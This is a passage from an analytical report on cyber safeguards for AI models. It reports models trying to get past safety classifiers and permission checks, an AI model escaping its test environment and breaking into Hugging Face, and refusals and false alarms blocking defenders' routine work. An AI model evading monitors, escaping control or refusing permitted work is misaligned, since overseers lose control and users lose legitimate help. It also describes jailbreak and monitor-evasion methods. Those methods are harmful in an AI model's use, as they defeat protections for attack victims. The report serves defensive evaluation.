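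That miss may have done little damage, because Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 lighter safeguards after judging it less capable. The same gap would be more serious on a model as capable as Opus 5. The test may also make every model in it look better than it is, because Anthropic drew the sample from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. The sample would therefore leave out any harmful search that the probes overlooked.

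Fable 5.1 also blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's tests, though much less than Fable 5 did.

The share of requests that classifiers flag is weak evidence of protection unless the reader knows how many of the requests were harmful. On the Frontier-Bench benchmark, the classifiers flagged 42% of calls to Fable 5 and 5% of calls to Opus 5, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the Opus 5 system card. He reports little change in resistance to attack. Part of the drop probably comes from a change in policy, since Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities and Fable 5 is not.

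Anthropic's Transparency Hub summaries of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 report how often the models refuse by themselves. They give no detection rate for either model with its cyber classifiers on, so a customer who relies on the summaries can't tell how often the classifiers catch requests that the models don't refuse. The full system cards contain many results that the summaries leave out.

The missing number makes a large difference. If the classifiers and the model made mistakes independently, the share of harmful requests that got through both would be

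(1 − r)(1 − d)

where r is the refusal rate and d is the detection rate. With Sonnet 5.5's refusal rate of 85.2%, a hypothetical detection rate of 90% would let through about 15 requests in 1,000. A rate of 99% would let through 1.5. The true share is probably higher in either case, because a request that looks innocent to the model is more likely than average to look innocent to a classifier too.

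### Tests with an automated attacker

Prepared examples can't show how a real attacker would react to being blocked by the classifier. Anthropic therefore built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the usual refusals. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get another Claude model to complete a task, and it could go back and try something else after a block.

The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities, creating ransomware and taking over a target system. Anthropic made them easy enough that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. When a model of similar or greater ability failed, it had probably refused or a classifier had stopped it.

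| Model and safeguards | Tasks the attacker completed |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, default safeguards | 73% |
| Opus 4.8, default safeguards | 57% |
| Fable 5, launch safeguards | 5% |

Fable 5's safeguards were much harder to get past than the earlier kind. Anthropic does not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

An automated attacker got past the safeguards on the two Opus models in most of the tasks. This is a reason for concern about mid-tier models, because Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 similar safeguards. The term "real-time cyber safeguards" can describe a system that stops nearly everything in this test or one that stops less than half.

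The drop to 5% also overstates how much harm the Fable 5 safeguards prevent, because an attacker who fails on Fable 5 can use Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic chose tasks that weaker models could do, so the tests could not measure the additional skill that the safeguards keep attackers from using.

By September, Anthropic had revised the test and rerun it on Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It removed two tasks, added seven and ran the test eight times per model. The new set includes ransomware, large-scale data theft, attacks on known flaws, remote control of compromised machines and self-replication. Software checks whether the attacker achieved its goal, so merely describing an attack does not count as a success.

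Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5. It also plotted scores for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but its written conclusion covers only the Fable models. The new scores are not directly comparable with those from June because the tasks changed.

Automated attackers have a particular advantage over human testers for cheaper models, because a developer can build one once and run it on every new release without hiring testers each time. But an automated attacker is limited to the attacks its underlying model can generate, and skilled people may find weaknesses that it misses.

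### Results from outside testers

Testers distinguish between task-specific jailbreaks, which get a model to complete one cyber task, and universal jailbreaks, which work for most or all cyber tasks. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous because an attacker can reuse them instead of finding a new one for each task.

Anthropic published the following results in its system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE are outside organisations that helped Anthropic test its safeguards. "Opus 4.8 variant" means Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to those on Fable 5.

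| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 variant | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two task-specific ones on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, later some steps of longer attacks; no reliable complete attack |
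| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 variant | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5's classifiers | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 variant | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
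| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 24 vulnerable code files and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two dual-use questions |

The public bug bounty, which paid people for successful jailbreaks, was by far the largest effort, at 1,000 hours. But unlike ordinary attackers, participants had no API access, so they couldn't use highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges that these limits lower its confidence in the result.

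Participants in the private bounty attacked Fable 5 itself, but the bounty was short and open only to verified participants. It received 2,000 submissions, a fiftieth of the public total. The combined results are encouraging about whether the safeguards stop amateurs, but less informative about whether they would stop a well-funded group with its own software.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but the unnamed partner got no harmful answers with 30 public jailbreaks. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers block known techniques well and are less effective against new ones made for the purpose. A developer that tests a model only against published jailbreaks will probably overestimate how well its safeguards work.

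Longer attacks were harder. After about two more days, the institute sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete an attack. The institute was still developing its method when Anthropic released the model. It also warned that the hours it spent do not measure how robust Fable 5 is, since it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test under time pressure.

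Anthropic states a modest aim for the classifiers, which it expects to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts. It promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public, so much of the protection depends on Anthropic noticing a successful attack. A private jailbreak used sparingly could last much longer than one posted online.

Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit is the most serious success in the table, because writing exploits is one of the main things the safeguards should prevent. The company had developed the technique on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. Opus 4.8 is much worse than Opus 5 at writing exploits, so the same technique could help an attacker more if it worked on a model as skilled as Opus 5.

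Fable 5.1 was harder to judge because some sessions involved two models. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that one was permitted work and the other ten were made up of requests its policy allows. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, but a less capable model had supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. If that is right, Fable 5.1 provided little uplift, but Anthropic does not report testing the weaker models alone.

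Models occasionally work around safeguards without a hostile user, which a developer that tests only human attackers would miss. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught Opus 5 trying to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions, and Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or faulty permission checks. This behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs for each model, and Anthropic judged that the models were trying to finish the user's task.

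### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Amazon researchers, working outside these programmes, found the jailbreak with the greatest consequences. The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 took effect on June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release. They barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States.

On June 26 the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

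Anthropic says the weaker models that reproduced the Amazon finding included other developers' models, such as Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also says that the classifier it trained in response blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

The 99% detection rate applies to the technique that the Amazon researchers reported, not to cyberattacks in general. Anthropic already knew about that technique when it built the classifier. Someone who finds a different technique would face the other safeguards, whose detection rate could be higher or lower.

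The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The end of the export controls is consistent with a favourable assessment, but the quoted judgement comes through Anthropic, whose product was under review.

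The bug bounty might not have found the Amazon technique even with more time, because participants had to get the model to complete assigned offensive tasks, while the Amazon researchers mostly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. A system can pass a test for severe jailbreaks and still have minor ones that alarm a government. In response, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

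### What carries over to cheaper models

Anthropic's testing already relies on using one model's results as evidence about another. Participants in the public bug bounty attacked Opus 4.8, and Anthropic applied the results to Fable 5. Both models had the same text classifier, and Anthropic trained their probes on the same data. However, each probe read its own model's activations, and Anthropic lists this difference as a reason for caution.

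If Sonnet 5.5 shares a text classifier with a model that testers have attacked, their results are some evidence about how well that classifier works. They are weaker evidence about Sonnet 5.5's own probe, and no evidence about how often the model refuses requests that both the classifier and the probe miss.

The choice of safeguards seems to matter more than the choice of model. With its default safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% of the automated attacker's tasks. When the same model had safeguards like Fable 5's, participants in the public bounty found only two task-specific jailbreaks. The two tests ran under different conditions, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the model's ability can't explain it.

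This is encouraging for extending strict safeguards to cheaper models, since a lower price need not make a model easier or harder to protect. It also means that the results depend on the exact settings. Fable 5 had an unusually wide safety margin, but Anthropic compares Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5, whose classifiers trigger much less often, so Opus 5 is the better guide to Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak for Opus 5 by September 1, but critical is the highest severity level, so less serious ones may exist.

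Wording that gets past a shared text classifier on one model may also work on another. Attackers can save money by searching for such wording on a cheap model before trying it on a more capable one. Trajectory Labs' five days of adaptation suggest that the transfer can take real work, even between versions of one system. Because models can share a weakness, a developer that repairs a classifier on its top model also has to add the repair to its cheaper models and test it there.

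Haiku 5.5 needs a different kind of test. It is so much weaker at long attacks that it would fail many tasks even without safeguards, so a low completion rate would be weak evidence of how well its classifiers work. Counting how often the classifiers flag harmful requests would be more informative. Completed tasks are a useful measure for Sonnet 5.5, because it is skilled enough to succeed when the safeguards fail. Anthropic could run its automated attacker against Sonnet 5.5 with the safeguards on, and then against Sonnet 5 to find out what an attacker could still do after a fallback.

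## What use of the models shows about misuse and wrongly blocked work

Once a model is on sale, attackers pick their own targets and methods, and customers discover which ordinary requests the classifiers flag. Anthropic's published threat reports cover only the misuse it caught. It has also published some figures on how often its safeguards interrupt people, but these don't separate correct interruptions from mistaken ones.

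### Which models attackers used

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group built an automated attack system around Claude Code, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. It says Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, including finding flaws, writing exploits and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic didn't identify which models the group ran in Claude Code, so the case doesn't show which tier of model the attackers used.

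Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers in the cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic did not specify which tier the attackers used in each case, so it is unclear whether Sonnet did the hardest parts of an attack or only the routine ones.

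Attackers' use of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus shows that they could do serious damage without a Mythos-class model. It doesn't show that they preferred cheaper models, because those three tiers were the only ones the general public could buy for most of that period.

None of the cases involved Fable, which fits Anthropic's view that Fable's safeguards greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But customers could use Fable 5 for less than a quarter of the period, because Anthropic released it in June and then suspended it for 19 days. Attackers may also have found that other models were good enough for their purposes. Sonnet 5.5 came out after the period ended, so none of these cases tested its safeguards.

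### What the attacks involved

Some attackers used Claude for tasks that the newer classifiers should flag. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, had AI agents decompile the software of network devices, look for flaws, and write and test exploits around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in one month. Opus 5's safeguards cover the core of this work, which was searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

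A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, automated hiding its malware from security products. Its AI agents checked whether the products detected the malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Anthropic prohibits this kind of evasion even for verified security professionals.

None of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing. Anthropic considers AI's ability to speed up and scale whole attacks a greater risk than its ability to write exploits. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In another breach, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

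A company checking its own app for leaked keys would make much the same request as an attacker looking for them. The search doesn't require a model that can break into a browser, so even a cheap model with poor exploit scores could be useful to the attacker. Classifiers that look for exploit writing would do little to stop this kind of attack.

Anthropic's earlier analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a different impression. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560 accounts, used AI to write malware or other offensive tools. The difference may be partly because Anthropic found the accounts with some help from automated safeguards, which probably recognise a request for malware more easily than a search for leaked passwords.

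The 2025 espionage campaign shows how attackers can get past checks on single requests. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their system split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and working on earlier detection of autonomous attacks.

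Claude's errors also made the attackers' work harder. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. These errors reduced the uplift, but developers cannot rely on them as a safeguard because better models may make fewer of them.

### Attacks on stolen accounts

Several attackers used API keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic reports that a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key to run attacks for roughly three weeks. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, used only stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics.

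A cheap model is somewhat more dangerous because it allows more attempts for the same money. This matters less when someone uses a stolen API key, because the key's owner pays for the tokens. The thief can choose whichever model helps most, regardless of price.

Stolen keys also complicate safeguards that depend on identity. An attacker's requests appear to come from the key's owner, and if that owner has verified access, the attacker could get the looser safeguards too. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the key that an attacker held for three weeks would have stopped working within one week. Replacing keys would not help while the attacker still controls the victim's computer. Anthropic found one group whose malware kept collecting new login sessions as victims created them.

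Criminals also want the restricted models. A Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group failed, but reserving the strongest cyber capabilities for approved users gives attackers a reason to target those users.

### Self-assessment after each answer

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also looked for misuse by having Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude notes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

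Users do not see the assessment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it is used for monitoring and offline review and does not block anything by itself.

The method needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and still holds the result in memory. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the extra computation at under 2%. The amount also falls as the model gets smaller, which is not true of a separate classifier.

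On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so a harmful conversation that both overlooked would not count as a miss. They also cover all kinds of misuse, including fraud and child abuse as well as cyberattacks.

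To test how well the method detects unfamiliar misuse, the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks, or of fraud, from the training data. The model still caught almost as many of these cases as before, ifeng.com reports. Attackers change their methods, so this result is more encouraging than a high score on familiar examples.

### Self-assessment on cheaper models

Zhang and colleagues report that the assessments improve as the models do. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers tested four model sizes, and that at a 1% false-positive rate the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The article does not name the four models. The 96% is well above the figure for Fable 5, so the two results may come from different tests.

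Business Today reports that self-assessment is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5, including Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The detection rates for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 could be anywhere between the smallest and largest models' results, and Fable 5's result does not reliably predict either rate.

A low detection rate matters less if Anthropic looks at whole accounts. According to 凤凰网, the system groups flags by organisation each night, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team. Suppose the team reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations, and that each conversation is flagged independently of the others.

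| User and model | Chance of a flag per conversation | Chance of at least three flags in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless user | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacker on the smallest model | 16% | 64% |
| Attacker on Fable 5 | 78% | Over 99.9% |

Even the smallest model would catch a busy attacker on most days if flags were independent, but they rarely are. An attacker who finds wording that the model considers harmless could avoid being flagged 20 times in a row, while a penetration tester could be flagged all day for authorised work. The method is also much less useful against someone who needs only one conversation.

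Anthropic could instead have a stronger model assess the cheap model's conversations. The stronger model would have to process each conversation from the beginning, which would remove most of the saving. A developer might therefore do this only for a sample of conversations or for accounts that already look suspicious.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model answers the user and judges the conversation. A prompt that persuades the model to help with an attack may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A separate classifier understands context less well, but the attacker has not been talking to it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

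The results support keeping both. When the researchers used self-assessment to block requests in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because the attackers could see what triggered a block and try again. As a hidden monitor, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. In September, it led the company to a group that used Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

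### How often the safeguards interrupt users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. This figure includes requests that the safeguards were right to flag, so it is not a false-positive rate. It covers biology and other fields as well as cyber.

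Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a session can contain many requests. Suppose an average session has 10 requests, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged. About 5% of sessions would then have a flagged request, but an automated task with 200 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one. Anthropic recommends long autonomous tasks as one of the main uses for Fable, so Fable customers may trigger the safeguards more often than the average suggests.

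The average also hides large differences between users. The overall rate could be below 5% even if every session by a security professional triggered a fallback, provided those sessions made up 2% of the total and the rate for everyone else was 3%.

Mowshowitz reports an 85% drop in triggers for Opus 5, which would put the rate below 0.75% of sessions if both figures count sessions from similar customers. The same drop would cut the chance of a flag in the hypothetical 200-request task from 63% to 14%.

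Opus 5 remains the best guide to Sonnet 5.5's rate, but the two rates could differ even with identical classifiers, because Sonnet customers may ask for different things. Anthropic also adjusts the settings after launch. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 as cyber capability increased.

Some of the reported false alarms involved ordinary reading. Understanding AI reports that shortly after launch, the question "What is protein?" caused Fable 5 to hand over to Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users could not ask Fable about its own system card. The card discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons at length, so a classifier could easily mistake reading about them for planning an attack. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon jailbreak also flagged routine coding and debugging more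 often.

Mowshowitz still defends the arrangement. He argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable without safeguards, so a customer who falls back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise be using Opus 100% of the time. The same reasoning applies to Sonnet 5.5 and its fallback model, Sonnet 5, if Anthropic would have withheld Sonnet 5.5 without them. The argument is less reassuring for a security professional who gets the older model for most of the working day, and it does not show that the classifiers need to flag as much as they do.

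### Blocked work during an incident

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), of Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that these interruptions do most harm when defenders are responding to an attack. When a model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the job by hand while the intruder, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse, continues the attack.

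Bianco's main example comes from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco notes that Hugging Face could switch quickly because it works with open-weight models every day, and that few other organisations could have done the same.

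The delay could be harmful, since Anthropic's threat report describes breaches that took two or three hours from first access to large-scale theft. But the Hugging Face case is a single incident, so it doesn't show how often refusals delay investigations. Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse, which would provide better evidence.

Mowshowitz understood from the reports that the commercial model was Claude, and blamed Hugging Face for not joining the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic recommends the programme to defenders whose work its safeguards block. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 expected Fable to become an everyday tool and urged Anthropic to give more vetted defenders access to Mythos-class models.

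Verified access works best for organisations that apply before they need it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder. A large security team can apply in advance, but a small company may not learn about the programme until the model refuses a request.

Narrower classifiers would help both, and Anthropic says it is adjusting its own to reduce false positives. Anthropic already classes incident response and malware analysis as benign in its published categories. If a cyber classifier stopped Hugging Face's investigation, that was probably an error under Anthropic's own rules, and correcting it would not require a looser policy.

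These problems matter more as the safeguards are extended to cheaper models, because companies are likely to use mid-tier models for high-volume work such as reading logs and sorting alerts. A fallback during that work can interrupt the first stage of an investigation.

### Billing as evidence about false positives

Under its billing rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for early blocks in biology, distillation and frontier language model development, but not in cyber. This indirectly shows that cyber had a higher false-positive rate than the other three categories as of September 2026. It does not show how much higher, and the rate could be low in every category. The rules also give no separate figure for Sonnet 5.5.

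Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knew at launch the safeguards would wrongly block many biology requests, and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. A few months later, biology was among the three categories with the fewest false positives, which suggests that a category can improve quickly. Part of the change may be due to the choice of model, however, since Opus 5 has lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5.

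Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block early, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for early blocks by its cyber classifiers, so that defenders don't pay for requests blocked by mistake. This gives up some protection against repeated probing, because attackers don't pay for those blocked attempts either.

Defenders can still pay for a false alarm if a cyber classifier stops an answer partway through. Anthropic charges for the input and the unfinished output at the first model's rates. It also charges for the fallback model's answer, but gives a credit towards the cost of processing the conversation again.

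### Reproducible results for API developers

Fallbacks can also make it hard for developers to repeat a test or compare two versions of a product, because the model named in the request may not be the one that answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports, for example, that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall.

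Those three numbers imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If a classifier update cut this share to 2%, and Fable passed the tasks no longer diverted at its usual rate, the overall score would rise to 22.7%. A developer might mistake the increase for an improvement in the model or in the product's instructions.

Turning fallback off does not solve the problem. When testers counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The lower score is a poor measure of Fable's scientific ability, but it may fairly reflect what a customer without a fallback would get.

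Results can also change from day to day, because Anthropic can update a classifier without releasing a new model. By the time Understanding AI published its article, the question about protein no longer triggered a fallback. A developer who reruns an old test may get a different answer with the same prompt, settings and model name.

Developers can limit the confusion by recording the date, the fallback settings and the model that wrote each answer. They can then report separate scores for the main and fallback models, and the share of requests each answered. For Sonnet 5.5, this would also give them a fallback rate for their own work, which is more useful to them than an average across all of Anthropic's customers.

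## How other developers protect cheaper models, and what open-weight models change

OpenAI set formal cyber protections for cheaper models before Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, covers Sol (the company's flagship at the time), Terra (a lower-cost model) and Luna (its fastest and most cost-efficient model). OpenAI treats all three as having High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds and the safeguards for each.

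### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. It can do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

The Critical level requires much more independence. A model reaches it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Neither level refers to a model's price or its place in OpenAI's range.

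To check whether the models reached the High level, OpenAI used 63 problems from hacking competitions, chosen because the older GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. Sol solved 96.7%. Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High, so rating Luna lower would have been inconsistent.

The models ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and Terra about as well as GPT-5.5, while Sol outperformed both. OpenAI reported that all three improved with more reasoning effort. A user can therefore get more cyber skill out of a cheap model by paying for longer reasoning.

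OpenAI ruled out the Critical level by testing Sol alone. It had Sol search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time with a large computing budget. Sol found promising memory faults and built parts of exploits, but never a complete working exploit. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and scored lower on other cyber tests. That is reasonable, since a weaker model is unlikely to succeed where a stronger one failed, but it does not show how dangerous Terra and Luna are below the Critical level.

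The outside cyber tests in the card also cover only Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol completed "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Terra performs similarly to GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. If the same is true on this range, Terra's result would be closer to 2 of 10.

A model's rank in one company's range is also a poor guide to how it compares with another company's models. Irregular reported that Sol averaged 28% on 11 CyScenarioBench challenges. Sonnet 5.5, a mid-tier model, averaged 46.1% on what appears to be a different version of the same test. The scores aren't comparable enough to show that Sonnet is stronger, but they give no reason to assume that a flagship outperforms a competitor's mid-tier model.

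### One level, two sets of safeguards

OpenAI uses probes, which it calls activation classifiers, on Sol and Terra but not on Luna. When a probe detects signs that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. The answer then either resumes or stops for good, so a false alarm may cause only a short delay.

All three models also have a two-stage monitor. First, a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology. Then a model trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules identifies what kind of threat, if any, an answer poses and blocks the answer if the risk is high. On Sol and Terra, the first stage also uses the probes, and a flag from either the classifier or the probes sends the conversation to the second stage. Luna's first stage uses only an updated version of the classifier that OpenAI used on earlier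 models.

The second stage never examines conversations that the first stage misses, so the extra classifier can make a large difference. Suppose the older kind of classifier misses 10% of harmful conversations and the probe misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the first stage would miss 2% of harmful conversations on Sol and Terra, compared with 10% on Luna.

OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's capabilities, and Luna is the weakest of the three at cyber tasks. The need to train and tune probes separately for each model may also have influenced the decision. Under this policy, High models don't all get the same protection. When OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in August to replace GPT-5.5 Instant, it again treated both as High and kept the safeguards from July.

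OpenAI also handles flagged requests differently from Anthropic. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, users can choose to retry a flagged prompt on a less capable model, while Anthropic's apps switch automatically by default. But IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* reported that OpenAI's safety plan included either blocking suspicious requests or redirecting them to weaker models.

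The difference matters mainly to honest users, since an attacker can choose a weaker model from the start. If a user retries on Terra or Luna, the same two-stage monitor checks the request again.

### Limits on scale and autonomy

OpenAI's rules depend heavily on how much of the work the model does alone. Users may have it help with human-led vulnerability searches, debugging, or running a company's security operations. Without verified access, they may not use it to run large-scale autonomous vulnerability searches or chain exploits together. Anthropic's rule for Opus 5 instead distinguishes source code from compiled programs.

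Limits on scale suit cheap models because a low price makes large-scale use affordable. OpenAI's worst scenarios are an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banks. It also designed its safeguards to stop small, moderately skilled groups from indiscriminately attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. Such a group may not need Sol's capabilities and could use Luna instead.

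If an account repeatedly tries to chain exploits, OpenAI may also block its requests more strictly, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or ban the account. Companies that build products on the API can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI restrict one person without cutting off the whole product. This would help with mid-tier models, which companies often build into products with many users.

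### How well the shared monitor works

OpenAI tested its monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples. The system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases and 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases. OpenAI does not report a separate cyber result for Luna, so the effect of leaving out the probes is unknown.

Missing a fifth of difficult cases may be less serious than it sounds. OpenAI argues that real help with a cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would soon find it too much work. If the monitor had an independent 19.4% chance of missing each harmful step, an attack with five such steps would get through about once in 3,600 tries.

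A universal jailbreak defeats this argument because the same wording works at every step. The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of OpenAI's safeguards, often within hours. Some let the model work autonomously for long periods on finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

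The institute knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the monitor's reasoning, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. An ordinary attacker lacks this information and would probably need longer.

OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. With blocking turned off, Sol completed 83.0% of CyberGym tasks using the best jailbreak found, close to its 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded in 10.0% of tasks. After repairs it succeeded in none, but that result applies only to this jailbreak.

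These findings matter for Luna too, because it shares the monitor and has no probes to get past.

### A cheaper model at the Critical level

OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in September 2026. In the GPT-6 generation, Astra is the flagship and Sol is a cheaper model. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Astra at about one-fifth of the cost.

Its successor reached the same formal level as the flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17 and quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both. The two models' safeguards may still differ, given how OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 family.

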